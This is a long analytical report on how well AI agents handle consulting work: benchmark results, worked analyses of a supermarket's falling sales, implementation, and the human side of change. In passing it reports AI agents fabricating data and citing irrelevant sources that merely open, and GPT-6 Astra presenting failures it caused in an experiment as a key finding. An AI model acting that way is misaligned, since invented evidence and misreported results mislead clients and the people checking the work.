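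Models tend to miss different things. Taking the best answer to each question from three models would raise the partial score to 92.8%. A consultancy could try to get some of that gain by having a second model review the first one's draft, although reaching 92.8% would require always knowing which answer is best.

### Planted errors

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, May 2026) tested three deep research agents, which are systems that search many sources and write a long report. Consulting experts wrote 70 assignments, each with two to four files. Clients' files contain mistakes that an analyst can pass on to the board, so the test included deliberate traps, such as a misnamed product line, tables in different units and a footnote that contradicted the main text. Each assignment had at least one calculation that gave a plausible but wrong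 result if the agent took a shortcut, such as using a simple average instead of a weighted one.

Each response went through about 15 yes-or-no checks. A former consultant from a leading strategy house or a Big Four firm also scored it from 0 to 3 on accuracy of facts, rigour of reasoning, relevance, correctness of calculations and format. A second expert reviewed the grading. Asthana and colleagues accepted a response only if it met all of these conditions:

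- no score of 0 on any of the five criteria
- an average of at least 2.5 out of 3
- at least 80% of the checks passed

The second condition requires the five scores to add up to at least 13 out of 15, so a response that scores an adequate 2 on every criterion fails.

OpenAI's o3-deep-research passed 11 of the 70 assignments (15.7%), and Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9 each (12.9%). The differences are too small to rank the agents. On 45 assignments, no agent produced an acceptable response. Responses passed 49% to 60% of the checks on average, depending on the agent, so most of the work was partly usable but far from ready to send to a client.

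The agents failed in different ways. Graders reported fabricated data in 48 of Claude's 70 responses, and arithmetic errors that carried through later calculations in 37 of o3's. In an assignment about delivery riders in India, Claude cited a Chinese data sheet for an electronic component and two programming forum pages. The links worked, so a reviewer who only checked that they opened would have missed the problem. In another assignment, a packaging firm would have based a commitment of about €4.5 billion on a single wrong revenue figure.

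These agents are old by late-2026 standards. The o3 model dates from 2025, and Opus 4.6 was the top model on APEX-Agents in February 2026 with only 30%. Newer agents would probably get more responses accepted. It is hard to predict how many more from their APEX-Agents scores, because few of those tasks require a long document, while this test grades format and heavily penalizes even one fabricated source. All 210 graded responses came from AI, so the study does not measure how often a human consultant's work would pass the same rule.

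### Comparison with professionals

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, does compare models with human professionals. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 mainly digital occupations in large sectors of the US economy, so it tests office work in general, not consulting specifically. Typical deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, much longer than those in APEX-Agents. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a professional, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

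GPT-5.2 Pro held the top score in February 2026. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that experts preferred its work 60% of the time and called a tie 14% of the time, for a combined 74%. Brand and Burnham caution that OpenAI has revealed little about how the experts judged, including whether they chose as a paying customer would or on superficial features.

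The newest published results come from other organisations, which use AI judges and do not compare the models with people. Mercor runs 213 of the 220 public tasks and reports a mean score. In mid-November, Claude Opus 5.5 was first at 88.3%, and the cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was close behind at 86.7%. These scores are not win rates against professionals, so the difference between 74% and 88.3% does not measure progress.

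Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, instead has a panel of judges compare the models' deliverables in pairs. It turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. Opus 5.5 was top with 1866, as Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* shows. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On the standard Elo formula, the gap of 266 points means that judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work in about 82% of pairs:

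1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 0.82

Two models that score within two points of each other on Mercor's scale are thus far apart when judges compare their work side by side. Part of the gap may come from presentation, which also matters in consulting. The gap suggests that two deliverables can meet nearly the same number of criteria while one is clearly better.

High scores on public tasks can also overstate the models' ability. Mercor has added 132 tasks to GDPval, and on this extended version Opus 5.5's score fell from 88.3% to 75.8%. The scores of four other leading models fell by between 9.5 and 18 points. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on the public tasks, or very similar ones, since OpenAI released them in October 2025.

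### From draft to engagement

Agents in late 2026 can do most well-specified analysis that takes a consultant an hour or two, provided the answer is in the files. For this work, the consultant's job moves towards choosing the question and checking the answer. In February, when scores were still low, Brand and Burnham predicted that once agents mastered these benchmarks, professionals would shift from doing tasks to delegating and verifying them, as programmers had, but that agents would not automate whole jobs.

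The evidence is weaker for finished documents because only four of the 80 consulting tasks in version 1.1 of APEX-Agents require a file as output. Law offers a comparison, since Mercor also runs Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks with deliverables such as memos and marked-up contracts. Gemini 4 Argon passed 76.7% of the law tasks in APEX-Agents but only 27.4% of those in Harvey LAB, where it was still the best model. The tests also differ in other ways, including their rubrics, so the document requirement does not explain the whole gap. But the gap is a reason to be careful about reading 95.3% as the share of consulting deliverables that an agent can produce.

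Each of these tests also ends when the agent hands in its work. In a real engagement, the client reads a first version, objects to an assumption, mentions a plan that was not in the files and asks for something slightly different. Brand and Burnham point out that APEX-Agents and GDPval include none of this back-and-forth, and that their tasks are separate from a company's wider policies and strategy. The tests also don't measure whether consultants do better work with an agent's help, which requires trials with human users.

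The tests also leave out most of an experienced consultant's week. Before building APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 77 management consultants, who reported spending 43.5% of their time on core work, 18.7% in meetings and 14.7% on other communication, with the rest going to administration, learning and unproductive time. Quantitative analysis took 17.8% of core work and research 9.9%. These two activities make up most of what the consulting tasks test and fill about 12% of the working week (27.7% of 43.5%). Preparing and giving presentations adds another 7%. Respondents to the survey as a whole averaged almost 11 years' experience, and junior consultants probably spend a much larger part of their week on analysis.

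## Can AI analyse a real business from its own data?

In benchmarks such as APEX-Agents and BusinessCaseBench, the agent receives a clear question and the documents it needs. A company that wants to know why its sales fell usually starts without those documents. Its records are in databases designed for other purposes, its departments count sales differently, and the cause may not be in the records. An analyst has to decide what to measure, find and query the data, test competing explanations, check the result and recommend what to do.

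Suppose a supermarket chain's quarterly sales in its northern region are €46 million, down from €50 million a year earlier, and the directors want to know why.

### Defining the measure and finding the data

The region's sales fell by 8%, partly because two of its 40 stores closed for refurbishment. Those two stores had sold €2.5 million in the earlier quarter. Sales at the 38 open stores fell from €47.5 million to €46 million, or 3.2%. The 8% figure matters to a finance director who has to cover the region's costs, but the 3.2% figure is more useful for judging whether shoppers are leaving.

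A language model can list definitions like these, but it cannot identify the one the company uses unless somebody has written it down. *Towards Autonomous Business Intelligence via Data-to-Insight Discovery Agent*, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), names inconsistent definitions as a main obstacle to automated analysis. The researchers work for Alibaba's instant-retail business, where they built a dictionary of more than 200 metrics, such as net sales, and more than 100 ways of splitting them, such as by shop or by customers' gender. Their agent chooses from the dictionary, and ordinary software turns the choice into a database query. If the agent uses a loose name for sales, the software substitutes the official metric and reports the change.

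The dictionary makes the figures consistent, but somebody still has to choose the definitions and the agent has to understand them. In a sample query from Wu and colleagues, the software calculates average order value by dividing net sales by the number of customers, rather than by the number of orders, as is usual. If 100 customers place 150 orders worth €3,000 in total, the usual figure is €20 and the dictionary's is €30. The software also treats a request for "week" as a comparison of weekends with weekdays. An agent that wanted the weekly trend would have to notice this in the returned message.

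### Querying the database

Analysts usually retrieve company data with SQL, the standard language for database queries. In *Agent Bain vs. Agent McKinsey*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models write SQL for business questions. They invented ten company databases, modelled on businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash, with an average of 26 linked tables each, compared with about seven in BIRD, an established benchmark for database questions. Some of their questions asked for a fact, and others for an explanation, a forecast or a recommendation.

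On the three harder types, many of the models' queries failed to run. The share that ran was 67.8% for explanations, 57.4% for forecasts and 74.5% for recommendations, compared with 88.0% on BIRD. The software dropped the failed queries, and the model wrote its answer from the results of the others. A reader could therefore receive an explanation that looked complete but was based on only part of the evidence.

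These figures are mostly of historical interest, because the models were GPT-4o and two of Google's cheapest, and they had no chance to correct a failed query. Agents now read the error message and try again. A query that runs but returns the wrong number is harder to catch, because it produces no error message, and Li and colleagues count it as a success. For example, a query that links the supermarket's orders to the items in them may count each order once per item, so that a €30 order with three items adds €90 to sales.

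### Testing rival causes

Sales are the number of visits multiplied by the average amount spent per visit. At the 38 open stores, visits fell by 4% and spending per visit rose by 0.9%, which together give the 3.2% fall:

0.96 × 1.009 ≈ 0.968

Shoppers who find empty shelves tend to buy less per visit, so the rise in spending counts against shortages as the main cause. The analyst then learns that a rival opened near ten of the stores. Visits fell by 11% at those ten and by 1.5% at the other 28. The rival now looks like the most likely cause. But if the same ten stores had also switched to a new vegetable supplier, the analyst would need to find stores with only one of the two changes to separate their effects.

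Wu and colleagues trained an agent called AIDA for this kind of work. After each query, AIDA updates a list of findings and marks each one as new, unchanged, reinforced or refuted. The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on examples of good analyses. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each step and learns to repeat what scored well. The reward for findings worked like this:

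- A new finding earned 1 point, overturning an earlier finding earned 0.7, and adding evidence to one earned 0.5.
- An invalid finding cost 2 points.
- Each figure in a valid finding that did not appear in the retrieved data took off 0.4 points, though the reward never fell below 0.1.

Another language model judged whether each finding was valid. A finding had to concern one of the few most important causes, so a true observation, such as rain on two Saturdays, was not enough by itself. AIDA earned 0.7 points for overturning a finding, which gave it a reason to abandon its first explanation when the data contradicted it.

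After 50 steps of analysis on 82 test cases from the Alibaba business, AIDA had produced about 70% fewer invented figures than an agent based on Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. Its total score passed the larger model's after about 15 steps. This shows that training on a company's own data and definitions can make up for a smaller model. The results are weak evidence that AIDA analyses a business well, because the test measured much the same things that AIDA's training had rewarded, and the other agents had no such training or only part of it. The score also adds up findings, so a long list can beat a short one, although Wu and colleagues describe the analyst's job as isolating the few causes that matter. They did not compare AIDA with human analysts or with the leading commercial models.

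### The same question five times

Companies rarely know the true cause of a fall in sales, so they cannot easily check whether an explanation is right. In a simulation, researchers choose the cause, so they can check the answer. Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, simulated a supply chain in which everyday goods pass from producers through a wholesaler to stores and customers. Some producers delivered poor batches of certain goods. The data did not record this directly, but it affected later demand, store orders, the wholesaler's allocations and sales. An AI agent had to trace these effects back to the deliveries and name the combinations of supplier and product responsible.

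The score was the number of correct combinations the agent named, divided by the number of different combinations in its answer and the true list together. If four combinations were at fault and the agent named five, three of them correctly, the two lists would contain six different combinations and the score would be 3/6, or 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models, most of them at both a low and a high setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, for a total of 15 configurations. Each configuration made five attempts under each of four conditions, or 300 runs. The average score was 0.36. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored best with 0.87, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.65. At the low setting, the same two models scored 0.37 and 0.11. More reasoning did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.46 at the low setting and 0.34 at the high one.

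Giving the agents extra summary tables or a clearer question barely changed the average, but making the traces of poor quality fainter cut it from 0.41 to 0.23. For the supermarket, a precise brief from the directors might help the agent less than a strong pattern in the data.

The main obstacle was that the same agent gave different answers to the same question. Łabędzki and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of an agent's scores over five runs divided by their mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low setting had an average CV of 2.0, the highest value possible with five runs. To reach it, four of the five runs must score zero under every condition. Since the mean score was 0.10, the fifth run must have scored about 0.5.

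To combine accuracy and consistency in one number, the researchers defined what they call business utility:

business utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

An agent that scores 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has a mean of 0.6, a standard deviation of about 0.49 and a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.82, so its utility is only 0.09. An agent that scored 0.6 every time would have a CV of zero and a utility of 0.6. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting had an average utility of 0.70, and no other configuration exceeded 0.36.

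The formula is a judgement about how much managers dislike unpredictability. Its two constants come from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments on how people value gains and losses, and nobody measured them for managers who read analyses. The main result doesn't depend on the formula. Several configurations found every fault on some runs and missed badly on others, so the data contained the answer, but the agents did not reliably find it.

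A consultancy could use this inconsistency as a warning. The average run took 13 minutes, so five runs of the same analysis would take about 65 minutes, even one after another. If the answers differ, somebody needs to look more closely. Taking the majority answer is of limited use. If an agent is right on 60% of runs and its errors are independent, at least three of five runs will be right about 68% of the time. For an agent that is right on 35% of runs, the figure is about 24%. All five answers can also agree and be wrong, because every run may misread the same table.

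Every model in this test predates the summer of 2026, so the newest models would probably do better. The study also covers only one business problem, with five runs per condition.

### From a cause to a recommendation

If the rival's new shop is the cause, a model might suggest matching the rival's prices. Quarterly sales at the ten affected stores have fallen from about €12.5 million to about €11.2 million, which at a 25% gross margin means about €325,000 less gross profit. A 3% price cut at those stores would cost about €336,000 a quarter on current sales alone, so the chain would be worse off than it is now even if every customer came back. To work this out, the analyst needs data on margins as well as sales. For a plan to be usable, the analyst would also have to set out who will do what and whether the store managers can carry it out.

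The older models in Li and colleagues' study did worst on feasibility, which measured whether a company could put their recommendations into practice. On a scale from 0 to 5, the recommendations averaged 2.23 for feasibility and 3.76 for structure. Two language models graded the answers, and GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.56 points higher than Gemini 2.5's. That difference is larger than the gap between any two of the models tested. The low feasibility score is still informative because both graders scored feasibility lowest of all the criteria.

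### Asking for what is not in the data

The cause may also be something that nobody recorded. A store manager may know that the car park has been half closed since spring, but an agent that works only from the sales database will not find out. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask the right questions. It used 423 practice cases that business students use to prepare for consulting job interviews, each split into a visible problem and hidden facts. A language model played the interviewer, using the case material. The agent had to ask for the facts it needed, do any calculations and make a recommendation.

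Another language model marked the whole conversation out of 10 for structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication. A simple agent that reasoned step by step averaged 7.12 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and 7.15 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best set-ups reached 8.28 with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.08 with GPT-4.1. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better than V3, averaging 7.06 with the simple agent and 8.10 with the best one.

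The successful set-ups learned from earlier cases, for instance by rewriting their own instructions after reviewing past attempts. Agents that only criticised and revised their own answers did worse than the simple agent, scoring 6.38 with DeepSeek-V3. The simple agent scored lowest on quantitative reasoning with both models.

Human graders broadly agreed with the automatic marks. Three people marked each of 500 conversations, and the model's overall mark was within one point of their average in 85% of cases. In a smaller check of 20 cases, people gave lower marks than the model did, especially for quantitative reasoning and communication.

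An agent that did well in the interviews could still run the business badly. Another part of EnterpriseBench had agents manage a simulated retailer's stock for 25 weeks, with slow deliveries and a sudden jump in demand. With DeepSeek-V3, the set-up that came second in the interviews had the highest cost of the nine, nearly three times the lowest. With GPT-4.1, the same set-up came third. The ranking depended on the model as well as the task, so a firm could not use an agent's results on one kind of work to choose it for another.

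Business analysts who write software requirements also spend much of their time asking questions. The interviews in EnterpriseBench resemble the start of that job but leave out much of the rest. The simulated answers come from a single consistent set of facts, so the agent never has to reconcile conflicting accounts. The agent also produces a recommendation rather than a specification that programmers could build from.

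A short requirement can leave several decisions open. If the supermarket's new ordering system has to warn store managers when fresh stock falls below two days' sales, the programmers need to know whether "two days' sales" means the last two days or an average, whether stock still on a lorry counts, and who gets the warning on a manager's day off. A language model can turn interview transcripts into a list of requirements, and could also list these open questions. If it fills the gaps with plausible guesses instead, the specification will look finished but may be wrong. EnterpriseBench is indirect evidence on this kind of work, and a mark of 8 out of 10 for a case interview is weak evidence of how often a specification would be right.

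### Real work at a research group

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of one another. Epoch is not a consultancy, but much of its work is gathering data, analysing it and explaining the results to readers, which is close to what a junior consultant does.

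In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The researchers caution that the models may have met the easier criteria, so a score of 65% does not mean they are 65% of the way there. In research planning, for example, the models proposed promising directions but struggled to design feasible experiments.

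Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' outputs too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Similarly, an analyst working with the supermarket's data might mistake a week of missing till records for a collapse in sales.

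Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of benchmark scores. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task.

The employee standard is the one that matters when deciding whether to stop checking the work, though it is demanding, and managers also send back people's first drafts. AI has already met it for one narrow job, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

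### What checking costs

Until AI meets that standard, a person has to find and fix the mistakes. Suppose an analysis takes a consultant 10 hours by hand. With AI, drafting takes 1 hour and checking takes 4, so the consultant saves 5 hours. If a third of the drafts turn out to be so poor that the consultant has to redo them by hand, the average time becomes:

1 + 4 + (1/3 × 10) ≈ 8.3 hours

The average saving falls from 5 hours to about 1.7. In general, it equals the time by hand multiplied by the share of drafts not redone, minus the time spent drafting and checking. The table shows the average saving in hours under different assumptions, with drafting always taking 1 hour.

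| Hours of checking | No drafts redone | A third redone | Half redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

If checking a draft takes four hours, AI saves no time once half the drafts need redoing. Run-to-run reliability therefore matters a great deal. If an agent is excellent on some attempts and useless on others, the consultant has to check every draft as if it might be bad. When a third of drafts need redoing, recognising the hopeless ones after one hour of checking instead of four raises the average saving from 1.7 hours to 2.7.

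The calculation assumes that checking catches every serious mistake. Catching them all may be getting harder as models improve. Mollick (2026), a business school professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models still do much worse than people in some areas, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. A checker can spot an invented figure by looking for it in the data, as Wu and colleagues' software does. It takes more skill to notice that an analysis answers a slightly different question or gives a minor cause too much weight.

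A firm could reduce the hours by using a second AI system as the checker. Yang and colleagues found that self-criticism lowered the interview scores, which is a reason for caution, but a different model with access to the original data might do better than an agent that reviews itself.

Some claims also take longer to check than others. A consultant can compare the supermarket's €46 million with the finance department's accounts in a few minutes. There is no such record for the claim that the rival's shop caused most of the fall in visits. To check that, the consultant has to review the choice of stores, the dates and the other possible causes, which takes much of the time needed to do the analysis by hand.

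## Can AI carry out implementation and corporate transformation?

Implementation takes the largest share of what clients spend on technology consultants. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) cites the market researcher Source Global, which puts that spending at $420 billion for 2026, including $236 billion on implementation and $140 billion on advice about new technology. An AI system that could only analyse and write reports would leave most of this work to people.

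### From design to daily use

Suppose the supermarket chain buys standard software to replace its ordering system. The project has seven stages, which overlap in practice:

- Design: the chain decides how ordering will work, including whether a store manager can overrule the order that the software suggests.
- Configuration: the project team sets the software's options, such as delivery days and spending limits.
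- Data migration: the team moves product, supplier and stock records out of the old system.
- Coding: programmers write what the standard software lacks, such as a link to the tills.
- Testing: the team checks that the system orders correctly, including in odd weeks such as Christmas.
- Training: store managers and buyers learn to use the system.
- Adoption: they come to rely on it and give up their old spreadsheets.

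### Coding and testing

AI has made the most progress in the stages that involve reading and writing code. Before a bank changes an old program, it has to find every other system that depends on it. The German bank Commerzbank used to need outside suppliers to work this out from source code and log files, which sometimes took months. According to The Irish Times, its head of AI, Oliver Dörler, says AI can now prepare such analyses within days. This is the bank's own account, and it covers only the analysis that comes before a change.

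Rewriting an old program also suits agents because the new version's output can be checked against the old one's. The supermarket's team could run a million past orders through both versions and have software flag every difference. A new feature has no old version to compare it with, so somebody has to judge whether the code is good enough.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is meant to measure this judgement. Each task is a real problem from an open-source project, and the agent works alone and submits a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric by the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The rubric covers whether the change does what it should, breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

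FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026 with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1 (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in the comparison published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the others earn points for the rest of the rubric, so a score of 49.1% is not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. If every task counts equally, at least 49.1% of the changes met all the blocking criteria, because no change can score more than 100%. If those changes earned 85% of the available points on average, about 58% of all changes met the blocking criteria (49.1 / 85).

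Benchmarks that rely on tests alone make agents look better. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had all passed an older benchmark's automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

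Company code follows internal rules that outsiders cannot look up. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from private codebases, in areas such as billing, tax and moving customers between systems. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, solving the task in 38.8% of its runs, or about 31 of 80. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a company could not let an agent work on its billing system unsupervised.

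Companies therefore use agents alongside staff. The German drugmaker Bayer is halfway through a six-year overhaul of a system built on SAP software, with 30 AI agents supporting the coding and testing. Bayer aims to need "significantly fewer consultants" but has not yet reported a saving. *IBM Consulting's Mohamad Ali Details 'Human Plus Digital Labor' AI Model* (Millward, 2026) reports that IBM Consulting runs 600 projects with both staff and agents, though that number does not measure how much of each project the agents do.

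### Configuration and data migration

In the old ordering system, the pack size of a yoghurt might be stored as the text "12x150g". The new system needs the number of pots and the weight of each in separate fields. An agent can write a program that converts every record in minutes. If the chain sells 20,000 products and 99.5% of the records convert correctly, the other 100 are wrong, and one of those errors could turn an order for 12 pots into an order for 12 cases, or 144 pots.

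Teams usually start by comparing the number of records and the total value of stock in the two systems, but that check would miss this mistake. So they often run both systems side by side for some weeks and investigate where the orders differ. An agent can compare the orders, but the old record may be wrong, and perhaps only the dairy buyer knows that the supplier changed the pack last year.

The boldest claims about automating configuration come from companies with products to sell. SAP says that planned changes to its products, including built-in AI, will cut the cost of outside consultants by up to 50%. Asked about that figure, Aiman Ezzat, chief executive of Capgemini, a consultancy that installs SAP systems, laughed and said: "We don't see 50 per cent". But he also said that Capgemini had redesigned the way it installs SAP to make the work cheaper and faster. Both companies have a financial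 interest in the question, since SAP gains if its software becomes cheaper to install and Capgemini earns fees from installing it.

A rough calculation shows why cutting the supermarket's consulting bill by 50% is ambitious. Suppose configuration, data migration, coding and testing make up 60% of the bill, and design, training and adoption the other 40%. If AI halves the cost of the four technical stages, the bill falls by 30%. To halve the bill through those stages alone, AI would have to cut their cost by 83% (50 / 60).

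AI can help with part of the other 40%. It can draft a design, write a training manual for each job and answer store managers' questions outside office hours. It cannot settle a dispute in which store managers insist on being able to overrule the system and the buying director refuses.

### Five things a client pays for

In a November 2026 essay, Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor divide the value of consulting into analysis, judgement, coordination, credibility and accountability. Neely (2026), in *Consulting firms were never really selling slides*, sums up their case by saying that AI is already very good at analysis, but much of the fee pays for the other four.

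Suppose the supermarket chain is considering merging its two regional buying departments. Analysis produces an estimate that the merger would save €3 million a year. Judgement is needed to decide whether that estimate is sound enough to act on. Coordination means getting both buying directors, one of whom will lose their job, to agree on a plan with the IT and personnel departments. Credibility gives the board enough confidence to approve the plan, and accountability means that somebody has to answer for it if the shelves are empty in the first month.

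Moshtagi and Kapoor add that analysis gives a company no edge once competitors can buy the same analysis from the same model. The advantage then comes from implementation, which is organisational work. But competitors can also hire the same implementers, so the argument works only if some organisations are better at changing than others, even with the same help.

The figures in the essay are weaker evidence than they appear. Spending on strategy consulting grew by 2.3% in 2025, which was slower than US inflation, so real spending may have fallen. Forecasters expect growth of 4% in 2026. Accenture's revenue from advanced AI tripled to $2.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, which shows that clients pay for help with AI but not which of the five kinds of value they are buying.

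The argument also fits a view that Kapoor already held. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation, STABL, based partly on the idea that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI's capabilities will. They present this as part of their worldview, so the essay on consulting applies the idea to an industry without testing it.

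### Persuading people

In *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?*, Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong (2026) calls getting a company to carry out recommended changes a "contact sport" that only humans can play. As *Consultant heal thyself*, by polymathmind, recounts the column's reasoning, anything that fits into a slide deck is becoming a commodity. Getting an organisation to act is harder, because senior executives have different incentives and beliefs, and much of what a consultant needs to know is political or unwritten. Consultants have to earn people's trust, find out what is really going on and build enough agreement to act. Analysis used to be most of the job, with this human work as the sauce, but AI is taking over the analysis and leaving "just sauce".

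The consultants behind polymathmind accept most of this, but reply that although analysis took up most of a team's time, it didn't necessarily create most of the value. They say an engagement requires judgement throughout, from deciding whether the client has asked the right question to deciding which of two conflicting pieces of evidence to believe. If Armstrong is right, a firm could hand the analysis to agents and save its people for the meetings, but if polymathmind is right, those people also need to have worked closely on the analysis.

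In the Mumbai experiment, most of the change came only when consultants stayed to help, which partly supports Armstrong. But no factory used an AI system instead of consultants, so the experiment cannot show that only people could have brought about the change.

Even if persuasion requires people, they need not be consultants. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, used software from Palantir, a data analysis company, in an eight-week project on its promotions and media spending. Its chief executive, Mark Barrocas, told reporters that technology suppliers working with the relevant department heads had been "much more effective" than an outside consultant who might not know the business. This is one executive's view, and planning promotions threatens fewer people than merging two departments does.

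### Do 70% of change programmes fail?

People who stress the difficulty of implementation often say that 70% of change programmes fail. The figure seems to go back to *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), a book by Michael Hammer and James Champy about redesigning company processes from scratch. They gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50% to 70% of companies that tried this did not get the dramatic results they wanted. Hammer later objected that others had turned the estimate into a general failure rate.

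By 2000 the claim had widened to all change initiatives. Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School wrote in *Cracking the Code of Change* that about 70% of them fail, but cited no data. Mark Hughes, a British management scholar, examined five published versions of the claim in *Do 70 Per Cent of All Organizational Change Initiatives Really Fail?* (2011) and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them.

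In a 2008 McKinsey survey of about 3,200 executives, roughly a third described their company's transformation as a success. In Source Global's latest survey of technology consulting clients, one in three called an IT transformation overseen by outside advisers wholly successful. The other two-thirds did not necessarily fail, since some may have partly succeeded. For example, a third of projects could succeed completely, half succeed in part and only a sixth fail.

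The surveys support the weaker claim that many large programmes fall short of what their sponsors wanted. They do not establish a failure rate or show whether the shortfalls came from resistant staff, bad software or a poor plan. The cause matters because better AI could fix bad software without making staff any less resistant.

### Could agents remove the coordination?

Much training and adoption work exists only because people have to operate the new system. If an agent placed the orders for all 40 stores, nobody would have to train 40 store managers to place them or persuade them to give up their spreadsheets. The need for coordination also falls quickly as fewer people are involved. Six people form 15 pairs who may need to talk to each other. If one agent does the work of four of them, the two people left and the agent form only three pairs.

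AI is already taking over some outsourced back-office work. Greg Meyers, the technology chief of the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, says that AI now does much of the cybersecurity monitoring that outside firms used to do, and that "those contracts are going away". Monitoring is an easy case because few people inside the company have to change how they work.

Handing a process to agents can itself be a large transformation. British American Tobacco is in the middle of a three-year cost-saving programme focused on AI. It began by cutting 5,500 jobs and outsourcing another 3,500, some of them to Accenture. The company told The Irish Times that external consultants had become "more important".

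Source Global Research draws a parallel with the 1980s, when spreadsheets made individual managers faster but left each working separately. Companies restructured only after enterprise resource planning systems, which keep a whole company's records together, gave them shared information. Even then, people had to change how they worked and needed help to do it. Source Global makes its money from the consulting industry, but the parallel is a fair warning against judging AI by what it does for one person.

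Agents also need to know what to aim for, and departments disagree about that. Suppose a salad costs the supermarket €1.20 and sells for €2, and the store bins any that are left. A missed sale loses €0.80 of profit, and an unsold salad loses €1.20. The best order is the one for which the chance of having enough salads for every customer equals:

cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of an unsold salad)

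= 0.80 / (0.80 + 1.20) = 40%

So the agent should run out on 60% of days. A store manager will object that customers who find empty shelves go elsewhere. If that costs another €1 per missing salad, a missed sale costs €1.80, and the target share of days with enough salads rises from 40% to 1.80 / 3.00, or 60%. The agent can calculate the order from either target, but the finance director and the store managers have to agree on which to use.

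Agents could therefore remove a lot of everyday coordination, such as the phone calls about tomorrow's delivery. People would still have to bargain over goals, budgets and jobs, which happens less often but matters more. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue more generally that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across the board, does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

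### Advice without a firm's name

Some clients already trust AI advice without a consultancy behind it. Several executives told reporters that ChatGPT or Claude can write a market research report almost as good as one from McKinsey or Boston Consulting Group in a fraction of the time. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Xavier AI, which began as a pilot and a classroom tool, now sells AI-generated slide decks on strategy, management and marketing. An article in Fast Company Middle East argues that AI threatens consultants' role of lending credibility as much as it threatens their analysis.

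These examples mostly concern advice that executives use themselves, which they can check against what they know and ignore if it looks wrong. Volkswagen faced a different kind of decision over proposals to cut as many as 100,000 jobs and end production at four German plants. The Irish Times reports that it turned to Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey. Executives have to defend a decision of that size to a board, unions and politicians.

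A chatbot's endorsement carries little weight there because the person who wants it can keep asking. Suppose a chief executive wants to close a division, and the board thinks the odds that this is wise are even. Suppose too that a consultancy endorses 90% of wise closures and 60% of unwise ones, since it likes to please clients. After an endorsement, the board should put the chance that the closure is wise at:

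0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

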